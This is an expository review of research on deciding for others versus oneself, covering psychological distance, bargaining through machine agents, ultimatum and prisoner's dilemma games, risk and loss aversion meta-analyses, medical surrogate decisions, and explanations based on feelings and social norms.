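# Deciding for Others Versus for Oneself, and Psychological Distance in Choice

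## Choosing for others, for later and through a machine

Psychologists and economists have long compared choices people make for themselves with choices they make for others, and choices about today with choices about next month. A newer comparison is between what people do themselves and what they tell a machine to do for them. A car trip can involve all three comparisons. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a guide to the driver-assistance software in the Model S, lists five speed profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth stays below the speed limit, while Mad Max is the fastest and changes lanes most readily. The driver's choice stays selected for later trips.

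Suppose a driver sets her car's self-driving software to the Chill profile on Sunday evening, while the car is in the garage. She could instead drive herself on Monday and decide whether to let a stranger merge from the slip road when she is already ten minutes late. These choices differ in several ways, which are easier to see if we change one at a time. If she sets the profile for a trip her father will make alone, he arrives late instead of her, so the change is in who bears the outcome. If she resolves on Sunday to let people in and then drives herself on Monday, she changes only how far ahead she decides. If she uses the scroll wheel to switch from Hurry to Chill just as the stranger starts to merge, she decides in the moment but the software does the yielding, so the change is in who or what carries out the choice.

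When she chooses for her father, she is a surrogate, meaning that she decides and he bears the outcome. With the stranger she has a conflict of interest, since every second he gains is one she loses. Research on choosing for others deals mostly with surrogates, while the experiments with machines deal mostly with conflicts of interest.

### Two kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) distinguishes four dimensions of it: time, space, social closeness and likelihood. Social distance depends partly on perceived similarity. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) count a person who seems similar to oneself as close and a dissimilar one as distant. Sunday's choice of profile is distant on at least two of the four dimensions,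 because Monday is a night away and the merging stranger may never appear.

Choices made through a machine also require us to distinguish distance from the person affected from distance from the moment of action. The first is how remote the chooser feels from whoever gains or loses by the choice. The second is how far ahead of the event, and how detached from it, she fixes the choice. If she fixes the choice on Sunday, she is equally far from the moment of action whether the other driver turns out to be her neighbour or a stranger, though she would feel much closer to the neighbour.

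Distance from the other person and distance in time can push a choice in opposite directions. A driver who never sees the stranger's face may care less what happens to him. But in the garage she isn't late, has nothing to gain yet by closing the gap, and may well be thinking about what sort of driver she would like to be. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) tested both expectations in experiments on bargaining through machine agents, computer programs that act for a person in an interaction with others. One hypothesis was that people would be less fair through an agent because the counterpart (the other player, or the other player's agent) would feel more remote. The other was that they would be fairer because writing a rule obliges them to think about every situation the agent might face.

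A single measure of "distance" can hide this conflict. De Melo and colleagues used an eight-item questionnaire, with questions such as whether one could relate to the counterpart or would accept them as a neighbour. All eight items are about the other person, so they measure the participant's distance from the person affected, but not how far ahead of the action the participant fixed the choice.

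### How experiments compare such choices

Drivers who like to set a profile in advance may be calmer than drivers who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix up the effect of deciding in advance with the effect of temperament. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to choose directly or instruct an agent, or to choose for themselves or for a stranger. With enough participants, the groups are then similar in everything except the condition being studied, apart from chance differences.

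In some studies, the same person both instructs an agent and chooses directly. In the first bargaining experiment by de Melo and colleagues, each participant played two different games, in an order that varied from person to person, but used only one of these methods for both games. Keeping the two groups separate helps because someone who has just given an agent a rule may then follow it merely to be consistent.

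Stakes may be real or imagined. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, had participants divide 10 cents and paid them a bonus from one of their games, chosen at random. In the same session, they asked participants to imagine having $10 to invest at a one-in-six chance of a sevenfold return. De Melo and colleagues used stakes between the two, having players divide tickets for a $30 lottery. Imagined stakes let researchers ask about surgery or a car crash that no laboratory could stage, but participants lose no money by giving careless or flattering answers.

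The counterpart, too, may be real or invented. De Melo and colleagues told participants that they faced another person or that person's agent, but the replies came from a fixed script, which kept the counterpart's behaviour the same for everyone. Brandts and Charness (2011) point out in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that experimental economists generally refuse to deceive participants.

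To compare results across experiments that use cents, tickets or points on a questionnaire, researchers often convert them into a standardised difference, written d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers scatter around their average. Take some invented figures. One group divides 20 tickets directly and offers 8 on average; another group instructs an agent and offers 9; the standard deviation in both is 2.5. Then

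d = (9 − 8) / 2.5 = 0.4.

If individual offers had varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 5, the same one-ticket gap would give a d of only 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 71% when d is 0.8, compared with 50% when the groups don't differ.

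The sign of d depends on which average is subtracted from the other. Calderon and colleagues, for example, subtract so that a positive d agrees with the theory they are testing. The estimate usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval that includes zero leaves open whether there is any difference.

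### The games

Much of the evidence on machine agents comes from three small games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The impunity game has the same rules, except that the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. If a proposer with 20 tickets offers 5, the payoffs are as follows.

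| Game | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Proposer 15, responder 5 | Proposer 0, responder 0 |
| Impunity | Proposer 15, responder 5 | Proposer 15, responder 0 |

If both players cared only about their own tickets, and each knew this of the other, they would play both games the same way. The responder would accept anything above zero, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer a single ticket. The games are useful for studying departures from this benchmark, and more useful together than alone. A large offer in the ultimatum game may be generous or merely prudent, since a proposer who offers too little risks losing everything. The impunity game removes that risk, and in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's version the proposer never even learns of a refusal.

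De Melo and colleagues follow the convention in behavioural economics of treating both near-even offers and refusals of lopsided offers as fair behaviour. A responder who gives up 5 tickets to deprive the proposer of 15 therefore counts as showing concern for fairness. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara point to another possible motive, spite, which is the wish to end up better off than the proposer. Spite can explain a refusal in the ultimatum game but not in the impunity game, where refusing only widens the gap between the two players.

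In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. The mathematician Albert Tucker devised the usual story, in which the players are prisoners in separate cells, for a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The prisoners cooperate by staying silent and defect by confessing. With points in place of prison terms, the payoffs might be as follows, with player A's first:

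| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, yet each gets only 1 if both defect, compared with 3 if both cooperate. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels them T (the temptation to defect alone), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone), and the dilemma requires T > R > P > S.

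Some definitions also require R to be at least half of T + S. Here R is 3 and half of T + S is 2.5, so two players who meet repeatedly do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Heavy traffic can also be a social dilemma, if each driver gains a little by refusing to let others in but this slows down the whole road.

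### Deciding on the spot or beforehand

A direct choice is one a person makes during the interaction, in response to what has happened. For example, the responder sees an offer of 5 tickets and accepts or refuses it.

An advance instruction is a decision or rule that a person sets beforehand for an agent to carry out. How much thought it takes depends on the person's role. A proposer can give a single number, the offer to make, while a responder has to specify how the agent should answer each possible offer. Instructions also differ in how much they leave to the agent. The agents in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues had almost no autonomy and did exactly what their owners had specified. A driver who picks the Chill setting chooses a general manner of driving, and the software decides each lane change.

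In an experiment that uses the strategy method, people state in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise. The experimenter then applies the answer that fits the situation that does arise. A responder deciding whether to accept a share of 20 tickets might answer for each of the 21 possible offers, from 0 to 20, or name the smallest offer they would accept, which settles every case. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the original, more elaborate version in 1967. His participants first played the game directly until they knew it well, then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise.

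Economists value the strategy method largely because it yields answers about situations that rarely come up. Brandts and Charness give the example of a game with 66 pairs of players in which the second player had a decision to make only if the first passed it on. Only five first players did, so the strategy method produced 66 observations from second players instead of the five that direct choices would have produced.

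In standard game theory, it shouldn't matter whether a player decides on the spot or beforehand. The economist Alvin Roth, whom Brandts and Charness quote, thought it might, because people who must submit a whole strategy have to think about each situation differently from people who can concentrate on the ones that occur.

The strategy method also helps researchers separate the effect of using a machine agent from the effect of deciding in advance, because people decide ahead of time but no agent is involved. De Melo and colleagues gave two groups of responders almost the same form, differing only in wording that told one group they were customising an agent and the other that they were reporting their decisions early. If both groups behave alike, and differently from people who choose directly, deciding in advance is the more likely cause. The agent is the more likely cause if only the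 group with agents differs from people who choose directly.

### Two research traditions and one question

Construal level theory began as a theory about time. Earlier research had mostly measured how rewards lose value when they are delayed. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman (2003) proposed that delay also changes how people picture an event, with its purpose and main features standing out when it is far off and its concrete details when it is near. They expected other kinds of distance to have the same effect and hoped to build a unified theory of what the psychologist Kurt Lewin had called psychological distance in 1951.

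Research on self-other differences compares what people choose for someone else with what they, or similar people, choose for themselves. Its origins are more scattered, in medicine, finance, shopping and other practical settings where one person decides and another lives with the result. It overlaps with research on psychological distance because Trope and Liberman count the step from self to other as a form of social distance. Some researchers have therefore applied Trope and Liberman's theory to surrogates. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* applies it to the choices of doctors and patients, and *Shopping for others* (2025) applies it to buying on someone else's behalf.

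Neither tradition originally considered machine agents. A person who instructs an agent still has her own stake in the outcome, so she isn't simply a surrogate, and she may be distant from both the moment of action and her counterpart. Either tradition might still explain why people's instructions to a machine would differ from their direct choices, or the explanation may lie in something else about giving instructions.

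## Risk-taking on behalf of other people

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have compared the risks people take for others with the risks they take for themselves, but they have not agreed on which are greater. In some experiments, people gambled more freely with someone else's money than with their own. In others they were more careful with it, and in others they took similar risks with both.

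### Results by domain

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney's (2019) meta-analysis, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, covers 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They counted a choice as risky if at least one option had an uncertain outcome, which covers both a 50% chance of winning £100 and asking somebody out. They included only studies in which people actually chose for someone else, not those in which people gave advice or predicted what the other person would do. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. A positive g means that people took more risk for others than for themselves, and a negative g means that they took less.

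| Domain | Studies | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Health | 11 | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Money | 31 | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| All studies | 49 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |

On average, people take almost the same amount of risk for others as for themselves, but only because opposite results cancel out. They take more risk for others in romantic decisions, less in medical decisions, and about the same in financial decisions.

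The relationship result is the largest but has the narrowest evidence, because all the studies behind it used or adapted one set of imagined scenarios in which people decide whether to start or deepen a relationship, for themselves or for a friend. The health studies also used imagined choices, often about life and death. Many of the money studies paid real money, but usually single-digit sums. The domains therefore differ in stakes as well as subject, and these studies don't show whether surrogates would treat a stranger's life savings the same way they treat small sums.

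Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, found a small average shift towards risk. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports their estimate as d = 0.10. He also reports that studies with high-stakes imagined scenarios found shifts towards caution, with differences from −0.66 to −0.78. Polman and Wu's results differ less from those of Batteux and colleagues than they seem to, because 0.10 lies just inside the interval that Batteux and colleagues calculated. An effect of 0.10 is also very small, meaning that a randomly chosen surrogate takes more risk than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 53% of the time.

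By contrast, an earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies by Pavel Atanasov found that people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves (d = 0.15), according to Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), a post on an economics blog. The difference was larger (d = 0.33) when people could lose something and disappeared when they could only gain. But Batteux and colleagues point out that Atanasov, too, found extra caution in medical choices and no difference elsewhere, so the average may mostly reflect how many of the 18 studies were about health.

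Batteux and colleagues also report an I² of zero. I² is the share of the variation between studies that exceeds what chance would produce, so zero should mean that the studies agree, which is odd when the domains are so far apart. I² is based on Q, which adds up how far each result falls from the average relative to its own margin of error. If 49 studies differ only by chance, Q should be about 48, and it was 42.3. Within the three domains, Q was 3.8, 7.2 and 11.4, a total of about 22, where chance alone would give about 47.

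So almost half of the total came from differences between the domains, and within each domain the studies agreed more closely than would be expected by chance. For the money studies, agreement that close would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. One possible reason is that the calculations overstated the margins of error. This can happen when the same people choose both for themselves and for others, but the analysis treats their two answers as coming from different people. If so, the I² of zero is poor evidence that surrogates behave uniformly.

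Across all domains, Batteux and colleagues found no sign that surrogates depart further from their own preferences when choosing for strangers than for friends and relatives, as they should if social distance made much difference. In health choices, they conclude that people take less risk for someone close than for a stranger, but their estimates don't support this: g is −0.26 for close others and −0.32 for strangers. Only the estimate for close others is statistically significant, and it is based on 11 results, compared with four for strangers.

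### Gains and losses

People tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take them when choosing between losses. Many would rather have £50 than toss a coin for £100, but would rather toss a coin to decide whether they lose £100 or nothing than lose £50 for certain.

People tend to avoid risk over gains and to gamble over losses, but both tendencies seem to weaken when the money is someone else's. In the results on money that Batteux and colleagues pooled, people took slightly more risk for others over gains (g = 0.16, with an interval that just includes zero) and less risk for others over losses (g = −0.26). In experiments reported in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017), people choosing for a stranger were less cautious over gains and less inclined to gamble over losses than people choosing for themselves. Choices for a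 friend matched choices for oneself over gains, and fell between choices for oneself and choices for a stranger over losses.

The average difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others can also be near zero because individuals differ in opposite directions. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney ran an experiment in which choices affected real recipients. They found that cautious participants took more risks for a stranger than for themselves, while bold participants took fewer.

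Regression to the mean can produce this kind of result. Some of the people who look very cautious when choosing for themselves just happened to give unusually cautious answers that day, and their next answers will probably be less extreme whoever they are choosing for. But this should happen with friends as much as with strangers, and the participants who chose for a friend showed no such shift toward the average.

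The results over gains are less reliable than those over losses. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), participants who learned about gambles only through experience were more cautious for others than for themselves over gains. The difference disappeared when participants also had a description. In *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk*, participants were also more cautious for others over gains, but showed no difference over losses. Small changes in how people learn about a gamble may reverse the result.

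### Loss aversion

Many economists and psychologists have suspected that surrogates are less loss averse, meaning that they give less extra weight to a loss over an equal gain. Economists write that weight as λ (lambda). With a λ of 1, losing 10 hurts exactly as much as winning 10 pleases, and with a λ of 2 it hurts twice as much. Take an even chance of winning 15 or losing 10, with all values here chosen for illustration:

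value = 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × λ × 10 = 7.5 − 5λ.

Someone with a λ of 2 values the gamble at −2.5 and refuses it, while someone with a λ of 1.3 values it at +1 and accepts it. The decision changes at a λ of 1.5. A woman whose λ is 2 for her own money and 1.3 for her brother's will therefore refuse the gamble for herself and accept it for him.

Under the formula, surrogates who are less loss averse (have a lower λ) should take more risk in gambles that mix gains with losses, but the same risk as anyone else when there are only gains or only losses. With only gains, λ doesn't enter the calculation. With only losses, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. For example, losing 5 for certain has a value of −5λ, and so does an even chance of losing 10 or nothing (−0.5 × λ × 10). The caution over pure losses in the pooled money studies must therefore come from something other than a lower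 λ.

In *Self–other decision making and loss aversion*, Polman (2012) found across eight studies that people choosing for others showed less loss aversion than people choosing for themselves. One study dealt with choices that involved no risk, two with gambling, and five with social matters such as status and being liked. The pattern appeared in all three settings, and also when people were paid for choosing and when real money was at stake.

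In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) ran a sharper test, using real money and a large random sample of the Danish population rather than students. People made the same choices for others as for themselves when the gambles ruled out losses, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Lower loss aversion (a lower λ) predicts both results.

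In an earlier version of the paper, Andersson and colleagues estimated λ by fitting an equation to people's choices, and attributed the extra risk to lower loss aversion. Such estimates depend on the equation. Vieider, Villegas-Palacio and colleagues (2016), in *Risk taking for oneself and others*, tried a wider range of equations, including some that allow for people misjudging probabilities. They found a lower λ for others when they used the same equation as Andersson and colleagues, but no significant difference with the rest. The Danish participants' choices show that they took more risk for others, regardless of the equation, but it is less certain that lower loss aversion was the cause.

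Füllbrunn and Luhan (2017), in *Decision making for others*, measured loss aversion in people who chose for themselves, for one other person, or for themselves and another person together. People were clearly less loss averse when they chose for the other person alone than when they chose for themselves, but this difference disappeared when they shared the outcome. This suggests that even a partial stake in the outcome is enough to restore a person's usual dislike of losses.

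The pooled data offer weaker evidence that surrogates are less loss averse. Batteux and colleagues had 18 results from money gambles that mixed gains with losses, where a lower λ should lead to more risk-taking. The average difference was −0.02 (interval −0.20 to 0.16). The interval allows for a small effect, and because the studies used different tasks, some other source of caution may have offset it. But the results don't show the lean towards risk that we would expect if surrogates were generally much less loss averse.

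### A test with professionals

Financial advisers and managers make decisions for other people as part of their jobs, while students and survey volunteers seldom decide for strangers. Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments in Norway with 1,337 people. The participants were financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in a local authority, leaders at a hospital, and a mixed group of employees and managers. Each read a hypothetical problem about pensions, layoffs or a salary negotiation, and rated their preference between a risky plan and a safe one from 1 to 9, with 9 meaning a strong preference for the risky plan. About half decided for themselves and the rest for a client or colleague. Everyone rated the problem twice, once with the outcomes described as gains and once as losses.

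| Participants | Number | For themselves | For someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | 271 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
| Local authority leaders | 237 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Hospital leaders | 239 | 4.28 | 4.27 |
| Mixed employees and managers | 590 | 3.47 | 3.42 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The only hint of a difference came from a further analysis of which plan the advisers picked, instead of how strongly they preferred it. In that analysis, they took significantly less risk for clients than for themselves.

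In all four experiments, people preferred more risk when the problem was described in terms of losses, by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so they were paying attention. This effect was easier to detect than a self-other difference, because each person rated both descriptions but decided only for themselves or only for someone else. The first three experiments had a good chance of detecting a self-other difference of about 0.36 to 0.39 or more, and the fourth had a good chance of detecting one of 0.25. The experiments are strong evidence against differences of −0.66 to −0.78 among professionals, at least in imagined problems. None of them could have reliably detected an average shift of 0.10.

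### Waiting on someone else's behalf

Some choices trade money now for more money later. Researchers measure impatience by asking how much a delayed reward is worth to someone today, and a common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D the delay and k the person's impatience. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the reward is £100 in ten months. Someone with a k of 0.1 per month values it at £50 today and will take £60 now instead. With a k of 0.05 it is worth about £67, and the same person would wait.

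People seem to be more patient when choosing for others than for themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Ziegler and Tunney, which found that choices became less impulsive as the recipient became a more distant relative. Social distance appears to matter here, unlike in the pooled studies of risk, but there is much less evidence. The person choosing also doesn't have to do the waiting, and waiting isn't always better for the recipient. A cousin who has to pay the rent on Friday may be better off with £60 today than with a larger sum later.

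### What doctors choose and what they recommend

A patient who can't decide between two treatments might ask "What should I do?" or "What would you do if you were me?" Medical Xpress (2011) used these two questions to introduce a national survey of American doctors, who answered them differently.

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (2011), Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher described an imagined illness to general internists and family doctors. One treatment gave a better chance of survival but could cause unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment for a patient. Among the 242 doctors who answered the colon cancer scenario, 37.8% chose the treatment with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 24.5% recommended it. Among the 698 who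 answered the bird flu scenario, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

To compare these percentages with other studies, we can convert them into d. For bird flu, the odds of choosing the deadlier treatment were 1.70 (62.9 to 37.1) among doctors imagining themselves as patients and 0.94 (48.5 to 51.5) among those making a recommendation, a ratio of 1.80. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives a d of about 0.32. The colon cancer figures give about 0.35. Both are close to the 0.30 that Batteux and colleagues found for health choices, even though their analysis excluded studies of advice. It is debatable whether the recommendations were more cautious, because they lowered patients' risk of death but raised their risk of side effects.

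Other studies cast doubt on the idea that doctors generally push patients towards more treatment than they would want themselves. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports a survey that covered an intensive cancer drug with a 1% chance of benefit. Among physicians, 7% would have taken it themselves and 3% would have recommended it. Among healthy members of the public, 10% wanted it for themselves, but 21% would have recommended it to a patient.

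The difference between what doctors choose for themselves and for their patients seems to reverse again at the end of life. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) cites an Israeli study in which over two thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia, although many believed that such tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores. In another study it cites, physicians chose palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, more often for themselves than for their patients.

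People's conduct can differ from their advice even when they judge the same option best for themselves and others. In *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* (2026), a survey of health workers in China, only 22.3% had a flu vaccination every year. Of the 90 who had never had one, 51 said they forgot. Ubel and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both groups to decide on paper, which didn't require anyone to remember an appointment.

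### Choosing for people and predicting their choices

A surrogate can ask what would be best for the other person or what that person would choose, and the answers may differ. For example, a daughter might think an operation would be best for her father but know that he would refuse it.

In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) asked participants either to choose for themselves, to choose for a friend, or to predict what the friend would choose. The scenarios covered physical safety and romance. In the safety scenarios, people were more protective of friends than of themselves. The prediction group made it possible to tell whether participants wanted the friend to be safer or simply thought the friend was timid.

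Imagining another person's view can also change how much risk people take. In one experiment in *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, people answering from their own perspective typically made 7 risky choices out of 10, while people taking a peer's perspective made 5. The experiment was small, and earlier researchers had found the opposite.

When a hospital patient can't communicate, a surrogate is usually expected to make the decision the patient would have made, a rule called substituted judgment. To test how well surrogates predict these decisions, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in an imagined medical crisis, then separately ask each surrogate to predict the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz et al., 2007) describes one such scenario, in which a stroke has left the patient in a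 coma and dependent on a breathing machine.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patients and their surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

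How good 68% is depends on how much the patients differ from one another. If nearly everyone wants a treatment, a surrogate can be right without knowing anything about the patient. A study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows how far this can go. Asked about a clot-dissolving drug, 97.5% of patients said that they would want it, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that their patient would. They agreed in 96% of cases. But two groups saying yes that often would agree by luck 95.1% of the time:

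0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951.

A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the surrogates achieved, and here it is

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A surrogate who said yes for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the actual surrogates. Across all four stroke scenarios, surrogates were right in 76.5% of cases, a higher share than in the 2006 review, but kappa was at most 0.18 and fell just below zero in one scenario.

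Later findings are broadly similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. It also cites some evidence that talking helps. In a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were more accurate, and in a 1997 study surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, gives a less favorable account of earlier research, in which such conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, so the conversations may improve confidence more than accuracy.

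Surrogates also don't always try to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that estimate what a patient would want. Five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. This attitude may be common. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a survey in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

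In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that they should decide as their partner would want, but couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside. Some of their errors may have come from the partners' different attitudes to risk rather than from misunderstanding what the partner wanted. A woman may know that her husband would accept a risky operation if the odds were good, but still refuse it because the odds look worse to her than they would to him.

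## Why people choose differently for others

People take more risk for others than for themselves in romance, less in health, and about the same with money, so any explanation of self-other differences has to account for why the difference changes direction. Psychologists and economists have proposed four main causes: weaker feelings about other people's risks, norms about what people should choose for others, the burden of responsibility, and attention to different features of the options.

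Suppose a woman works in an insurance office, and a small theatre company offers her the work she has always wanted. The job pays less, and the company may fold within a year. She asks a friend what to do. In her place he would stay at the insurance office, but he may well tell her to take the theatre job. Some of the proposed causes would explain that advice, while others would lead us to expect him to tell her to stay.

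### Weaker feelings

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that emotions such as dread affect risky choices directly, and not only through a calculation of odds and payoffs. Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, had already used this idea to explain how people predict each other's choices. People feel their own dread of a gamble strongly, but find it hard to imagine that a stranger's dread is just as strong. They therefore expect the stranger to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff, and has no preference between £50 and a coin toss for £100. In symbols,

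predicted preference = w × own preference + (1 − w) × neutral preference,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the other person becomes easier to imagine. Take a scale of risk-taking from 1 to 8, with 4.5 as neutral, and someone who scores 3. With a w of 0.5 he expects a stranger to score 3.75. With a w of 1 he expects the stranger to score 3, the same as himself.

In Hsee and Weber's first study, 99 students in Chicago chose between a coin toss for $2,000 and sums from $400 to $1,600 for certain, and predicted what a typical American student would choose. They also answered similar questions about fines. For both winnings and fines, the students chose cautiously and expected others to be less cautious. In a second study, 159 students in a college dining hall made predictions either about students in general or about whoever was sitting nearest. They expected students in general to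 take more risk than they would themselves, but didn't expect this of the person nearby. People learn little about a stranger's taste for gambling by looking at him, so extra information probably doesn't explain the difference. The pattern held in a third study, which offered $50 for a perfect prediction.

Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk*, found that when people were inclined to gamble, they expected others to gamble less than those others actually did. This is evidence against the possibility that the students in the first study simply thought other people are bolder. The first study left that possibility open because its students were cautious about both winnings and fines.

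A surrogate has to choose, not just predict, and weaker feeling could affect that choice in two ways. He may try to choose as the other person would and get the prediction wrong, or he may lack the fear that would hold him back if he were choosing for himself. Either way, cautious people would take more risks for strangers than for themselves, and bold people would take fewer. Batteux and her co-authors found this shift in choices for strangers but not for friends in their 2017 experiment with real recipients.

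Wray and Stone (2005), in *The Role of Self-Esteem and Anxiety in Decision Making*, studied decisions about relationships and found more direct signs that fear is missing when people choose for others. Participants with high anxiety or low self-esteem made more cautious choices than other participants for themselves, but not for someone else. Andersson and colleagues also think weaker emotion may explain why their Danish participants accepted more risk of loss for others than for themselves.

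Choices about physical danger are much harder for this account to explain. Stone and colleagues asked students about putting up an overly heavy shelf, which might fall and injure someone. Of those deciding for themselves, 23% would put it up, but only 11% of those deciding for a friend would have the friend do so. If people mainly fear more for themselves, they should have been more careful about their own shelf. One could reply that the relevant feeling is irritation at having to find another place for one's books, which people also feel less on a friend's behalf. But unless the account can predict which feeling will dominate, it could explain a shift in either direction.

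### Social values

In 2008, Eric Stone and Leigh Allgaier proposed that people deciding for others follow a norm, choosing whatever people generally approve of in that kind of situation without weighing the pros and cons in detail. When people decide for themselves, approval is only one of many considerations. If they are right, people will take more risk for others than for themselves where their society admires boldness, less where it admires caution, and about the same where it admires neither.

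The 2008 experiments, which Stone and colleagues summarise, fit the theory but tested only half of it. Participants valued risk-taking in minor romantic decisions, such as whether to ask for a date, but not in financial or more serious relationship decisions. Earlier studies had typically found that people chose differently for others only in the minor romantic decisions. Participants also judged the timid choice less appropriate when made for someone else than for oneself.

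Stone and colleagues tested whether the difference reverses where people value caution. They first measured values by asking 309 students whether a person who takes a risk or one who doesn't was closer to how they would behave, and which was closer to how their ideal self would behave. Another 270 students then decided for themselves, decided for a named friend, or predicted what that friend would decide. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the risky option.

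| | Physical safety | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| How I would behave | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| How my ideal self would behave | 29.8% | 63.1% |
| Decision for oneself | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| Decision for a friend | 18.0% | 77.2% |
| Prediction of the friend's decision | 32.4% | 53.1% |

The first two rows cover a wider set of scenarios than the other three, so only comparisons within each group are meaningful. In both domains, decisions for a friend moved toward the ideal self. They also moved well away from the predictions, which suggests that people weren't just trying to do what their friend would have done.

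A second experiment, with 312 students, showed an even clearer difference between choosing and predicting. The scenarios concerned a bird flu outbreak, a radioactive bomb and hand washing in flu season. Students who made decisions were more careful for a friend than for themselves, while students who made predictions expected the friend to be less careful than they themselves would be.

These results are evidence against the idea that surrogates choose wrongly because of prediction errors. The evidence is weaker for strangers, because the participants were thinking of a close friend with similar values, whose feelings should be easy to imagine. But the 2008 experiments also found that people chose differently for a "typical student" than for themselves, and again found no prediction error that could explain the difference.

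The theory also implies that stronger norms should produce larger self-other differences. In the first experiment, the two had a correlation of 0.69 across the 12 scenarios, after allowing for the difference between romance and safety. Part of this correlation may be an artefact. In the safety scenarios, it came mainly from the gap between ideal and actual behaviour. When hardly anyone would take the risk, both that gap and the self-other difference have to be small. For example, only 14% of students would leave their own broken smoke detector unreplaced, so the figure for a friend could not be much lower (it was 9%). Stone and colleagues also picked scenarios with clear norms, so the differences they found are probably larger than those in everyday decisions.

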